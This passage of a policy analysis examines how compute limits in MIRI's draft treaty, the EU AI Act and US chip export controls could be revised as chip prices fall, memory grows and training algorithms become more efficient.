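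Falling chip prices matter more to a rule that counts in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 by the end of 2025. If bit-operations weight speed by bit length, as TPP does, the cost of 16 H100s' computing power fell from about $450,000 to $180,000 over that period. If Epoch AI's fitted trend of 49% more computing power per dollar each year continued, the cost would fall to about $55,000 by the end of 2028. These averages give most weight to the best-selling chips, so a private buyer might pay more. Even so, MIRI's assurance that few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips gets weaker every year, because the same computing power costs less.

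The draft also asks governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Many desktop graphics cards are about a third as fast as a data-centre chip. If they improve at the rate Rahman measured, they will pass one H100-equivalent in under four years, and the draft will then be asking governments to monitor shops' sales to gamers.

### Memory and speed

Memory used to improve more slowly than speed. Epoch AI studied 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*. ALLPCB reports that Epoch found speed doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity about every 4 years, and memory bandwidth about every 4.1 years. At those rates, a chip's speed per gigabyte doubles every 5.4 years. Starting from the H100's ratio, a cluster with the speed of 16 H100s would hold only about 640 GB after 5.4 years. Owners would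 always reach MIRI's speed limit first, so the memory limit would have no effect.

The step from the A100 to the H100 fitted that pattern, but in more recent chips memory has grown faster than speed. From the H100 to the B300, FP16 speed increased about 2.3-fold and memory 3.6-fold. As a result, B300s with the combined FP16 speed of 16 H100s have about 2,030 GB of memory, well over MIRI's limit of 1,280 GB.

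Industry totals also suggest that speed alone now misses much of the growth in AI hardware's capacity. Over one year, the world's capacity to run models as agents grew 4.6 times, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times, according to a November 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The capacity figure uses an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also reports that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1 times a year, while its *Trends in AI* puts growth in the computing power sold each quarter at 2.5 times a year. These last two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a running total, which grows quickly from a small start, and the second covers only new sales.

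If a typical buyer's chips changed in the same way, a speed limit set in late 2025 would allow about 1.8 times as much of this capacity a year later. Manufacturers may struggle to keep adding memory at this rate, because AI chips used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory made in 2025 and prices jumped in early 2026. The ratio has moved in both directions within a few years, so MIRI would do better to review its two limits separately than to assume a trend.

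### Better algorithms

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites research finding that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. MIRI infers that the cluster size that triggers monitoring would have to shrink just as fast. In the formula for the number of chips to allow, the factor for better algorithms would triple every year.

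| Years of progress at this rate | Cluster that matches the original limit | Time for 16 H100s to match an original 10^24 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| 1 | 5.3 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.8 | 81 days |
| 3 | 0.6 | 27 days |

The last column assumes FP8 and 50% utilisation, as MIRI does. After three years, a rule would have to cover single chips to stay as strict as it was at first. MIRI warns that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and considers monitoring them undesirable even if it were possible.

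MIRI's limit has some slack because MIRI expects models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be harmless at first. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of that size would match the largest training runs of 2025 in a little under six years, which is a short time for a treaty meant to last decades.

The threefold figure is a historical average, and the estimates in the law-journal article imply a slightly lower one, about 2.5 times a year. Progress is also uneven. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Regulators would have plenty of time to prepare for a steady threefold gain, but they might get no warning of a jump like that. Erben and colleagues add that measuring these gains at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, so a regulator may not know how out of date its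 limit is.

MIRI mainly proposes to slow the drift itself. Its draft would ban research that makes training much more efficient and allow only approved methods in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would also see what models trained in the permitted range can do, so they could tell whether progress was continuing despite the ban.

### Keeping the unit and changing the limit

None of these changes requires a new unit. MIRI defines the H100-equivalent as a fixed speed, so it can stay in use after the H100 is obsolete. Horsepower was popularised to compare steam engines with horses, and engineers kept using it long after engines had replaced the horses. Analysts already use the H100-equivalent for other companies' chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that quarterly shipments of Broadcom's TPUs had reached 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also keeps a database of more than 180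 accelerators, which a treaty body could use as a starting point for an official conversion table.

A constant unit makes changes to the limit easy to see. If MIRI's limit fell from 16 H100-equivalents to five, readers could easily tell that the rule had become about three times as strict. If negotiators also switched the unit to NVIDIA's B200, the new limit would be 2.2 B200s, and few readers would know whether it had risen or fallen. MIRI kept counting in H100s when it added its memory limit in April 2026. Its later change to the H100's listed speed was a worse revision, because it changed the size of the unit and so moved the limit without anyone deciding to.

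The unit works less well when a single count of H100s sets both the memory limit and the speed limit, because the memory limit should fall more slowly as algorithms improve. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the two limits as separate numbers and using "16 H100s" only to explain their starting values.

### Ways to revise a limit

| Method | Example | Who changes the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
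| Number in a statute | California's 10^26 operations | The legislature | Slow to change |
| Number that officials can amend | The EU's 10^25 operations | The European Commission | A new government can reverse it |
| Product name with "equivalents" | The 2025 licence requirement for chips like the H20 | Officials, by interpretation | Unclear at the edges |
| Index to the best chip or largest model | One tenth of the largest known training run | Nobody, since it moves by itself | Companies can influence it |
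| Technical body with delegated power | MIRI's draft treaty | Appointed experts | Needs staff and trust |

A number in a statute gives companies certainty, but legislatures often leave technical definitions unchanged for years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that some definitions have become useless or even counterproductive because regulators failed to update them for new technologies. Numbers in treaties can be even harder to change. Governments have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty, and have adapted to new problems through review conferences and further treaties.

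Most drafters of compute limits have therefore let officials change the number, as President Biden's executive order did. The AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower its threshold, and SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have given the job to a new state agency. Congress could also let an agency put a new limit into force before taking public comments. The law-journal article also recommends fixed review dates. All the US federal agencies in one survey reported that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, and agencies were more likely to do the reviews when the law set a clear interval.

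Naming a product and its "equivalents" is quick and shows exporters what officials are worried about. However, the reference chip stays the same until officials name another, and meanwhile someone has to decide whether each new chip is equivalent. Including the chip's specifications in the rule removes most of the uncertainty about equivalence, but the rule then works as a numerical limit, and the product name is only a label.

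Indexing the limit to the best chip on sale removes the need for revisions, but it can move the limit the wrong way. If MIRI allowed 16 of the best chip, an unregistered cluster of NVIDIA GB300s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days in FP8, compared with two years for 16 H100s. Each new chip would loosen the limit, even though better algorithms would be a reason to tighten it. An index makes more sense for export controls that aim to preserve a lead, but it would give NVIDIA influence over the limit. The American limit of January 2026, a TPP of 21,000, is 35% of the GB300's highest score. If officials had written it as 35% of the best American chip, NVIDIA could raise it to 42,000, enough to allow exports of the B200, by launching a chip twice as fast.

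SB 1047 indexed its threshold to compute prices in a less obvious way. It would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute cost over $100 million. This condition would have protected small developers, but if performance per dollar rose 49% a year, a run that cost just over $100 million would cost about $45 million two years later and fall outside the bill.

Some researchers have proposed correcting for algorithms instead, by setting limits in "effective compute", much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency would fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 by 2026. This would move the limit in the right direction, but there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment. The result depends on which performance test the regulator uses, and developers would have good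 reason to dispute that choice.

### MIRI's thirty-day changes

MIRI's draft makes an expert organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, responsible for most technical changes. Its Director-General proposes them, and the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can veto them. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the training limits, the boundaries of restricted research and the size of a covered cluster, but each change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

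The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, can renew the term once, and can dismiss the Director-General at any time. It decides by consensus. Other governments can recommend amendments to the treaty, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. A review conference of all members would meet every three years, which MIRI acknowledges may be too seldom. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would improve 27-fold between conferences, so most updates would have to be made through the Director-General's powers.

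The consensus rule, which MIRI presents as protection against pressure to relax the treaty, makes the limit equally hard to tighten. If the Director-General cut the limit from 16 H100s to eight and one of the two governments objected, the limit would return to 16 after 30 days. Another clause gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and the draft leaves open whether a member could use it before the 30 days ended. Negotiators could instead let an emergency reduction stand until the Council agreed to reverse it. The United States and China might refuse to give an official that much power, but the change would fit MIRI's view that a limit set too high is far more dangerous than one set too low.

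The emergency power also fits badly with the rest of the draft. Governments update their registers of clusters every 90 days, so a 30-day reduction could begin and end between two updates. The draft gives governments 120 days to consolidate covered clusters after the treaty takes effect, but no such period after the limit changes. Someone with 12 H100s could therefore be in breach overnight, and could not comply by splitting them up, because the draft forbids dividing a cluster to avoid the rules. A short grace period for registration, with an immediate ban on new training runs, would solve most of these problems.

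### Raising the EU's threshold

Erben and colleagues studied the opposite problem for the European Commission's science service. The AI Act's threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, but the compute used to train them grows each year by a factor of four to five by their estimate, and five by Epoch AI's November 2026 figure. A fixed threshold of 10^25 operations therefore covers more models every year. In Erben and colleagues' projections for dates up to August 2026, the number of models above the threshold ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for a regulator to plan its staffing.

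One proposal is to set the threshold so that it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The regulator would estimate how fast training runs are growing and set the threshold high enough to last until the next review. If reviews were six months apart, it would allow for training runs to about double in size between them. The regulator would also publish the range it expected for future thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and developers need to know which rules will apply when it ends. Tests showing that the covered models posed little risk would be a reason to raise the threshold further.

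Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort. A lower number would bring in many older models, and they would rather handle the spread of old abilities to smaller models by other means. They tentatively preferred continuous assessment by a permanent expert body to an automatic index or reviews at fixed intervals. Developers might still time their announcements to influence the assessment, and unexpected changes could catch companies in the middle of a project. A regulator could limit this by setting a minimum time between changes, except in emergencies.

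The Commission has kept its threshold at 10^25 operations since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. If it had raised the threshold in line with training compute, the figure would have reached between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26 two years later. That is at least 140 times the roughly 1.1 × 10^24 that would have resulted from lowering the threshold to offset a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

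The AI Act gives some support to both approaches. Its preamble mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to adjust the threshold, which suggests lowering it. But the Act defines the abilities it covers by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold as those models grow. The definition seems the better guide to the threshold's purpose. MIRI's limits are instead meant to keep models below a fixed level of danger, so they can only stay where they are or fall.

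### Do hardware limits always lag behind?

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that revising hardware limits is futile. It calls the American approach "whack-a-mole" because when officials restrict one product, manufacturers sell another just below the limit, and better software makes the permitted chips more useful. When the 2023 rules covered NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,285, NVIDIA made a slightly weaker version for China, the 4090D.

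Gupta and colleagues' main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent reported that it had trained the model on H20s, which it could buy legally, and the model matched or beat leading open models on several tests. Gupta and colleagues examined the training code to see how. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Tencent trained it mostly in a 16-bit format. Tencent used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software to split the model's parameters, gradients and optimiser values across the memory of many chips and servers, and had the chips exchange data directly over a fast network. Gupta and colleagues also point to the H20's 96 GB of memory, and argue that memory can matter more than speed when a developer has few chips.

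The example shows that a strong model does not require the best chips, but it is weaker evidence that the limits had no effect. By TPP, Tencent needed nearly seven H20s to match one H100. Gupta and colleagues instead put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, a much smaller gap. They do not estimate how many chips Tencent used or what the same run would have cost on H100s, so the extra cost could have been trivial or severe.

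American developers can also use the same software on better chips. If a technique doubles what both an H20 and an H100 can do, the Chinese developer is no closer to catching up. The criticism is therefore weaker against export controls, which aim to preserve a lead, than against MIRI's limits, which aim to keep everyone below a fixed level. MIRI agrees about the problem, which is why it would restrict research as well as chips.

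Defenders of hardware limits can also reply that a limit can be useful without stopping everyone. The law-journal article treats a compute threshold as a filter for deciding where regulators should look more closely. MIRI justified its memory limit partly by how much it would raise an evader's costs. By that standard, a limit that lags behind the newest products can still be worth having, as long as evading it remains expensive. But regulators could use this argument as an excuse never to check the limit. A regulator that relies on it should estimate the cost of evasion at each review, and change or drop the limit when that cost becomes small.

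Gupta and colleagues propose that the US government identify harmful uses of AI and maintain up-to-date tests for them. Officials would then train models on restricted hardware to estimate what Chinese developers could achieve. This wouldn't stop anyone from training a model, so it couldn't replace a limit in a treaty like MIRI's. But it would provide direct evidence of how much a given set of chips can do with current software, which every method of revision lacks.

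They expected officials either to keep extending the controls or to try something more selective. Officials extended the controls to the H20 in April 2025, reversed that decision within months, and later opened the way to H200 sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the H200 a significant increase over the H20, the previous ceiling for Chinese buyers. So the largest change in what China could legally buy came from a political decision, not from software or a cleverly designed chip.

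The charge of lateness is better supported for remote access. Gupta and colleagues pointed out that two Chinese companies under American sanctions, iFlytek and SenseTime, had rented A100s through a cloud provider, as the Financial Times reported in March 2023. The American rule restricting remote access to large data centres took effect in November 2026, more than three and a half years after that report.
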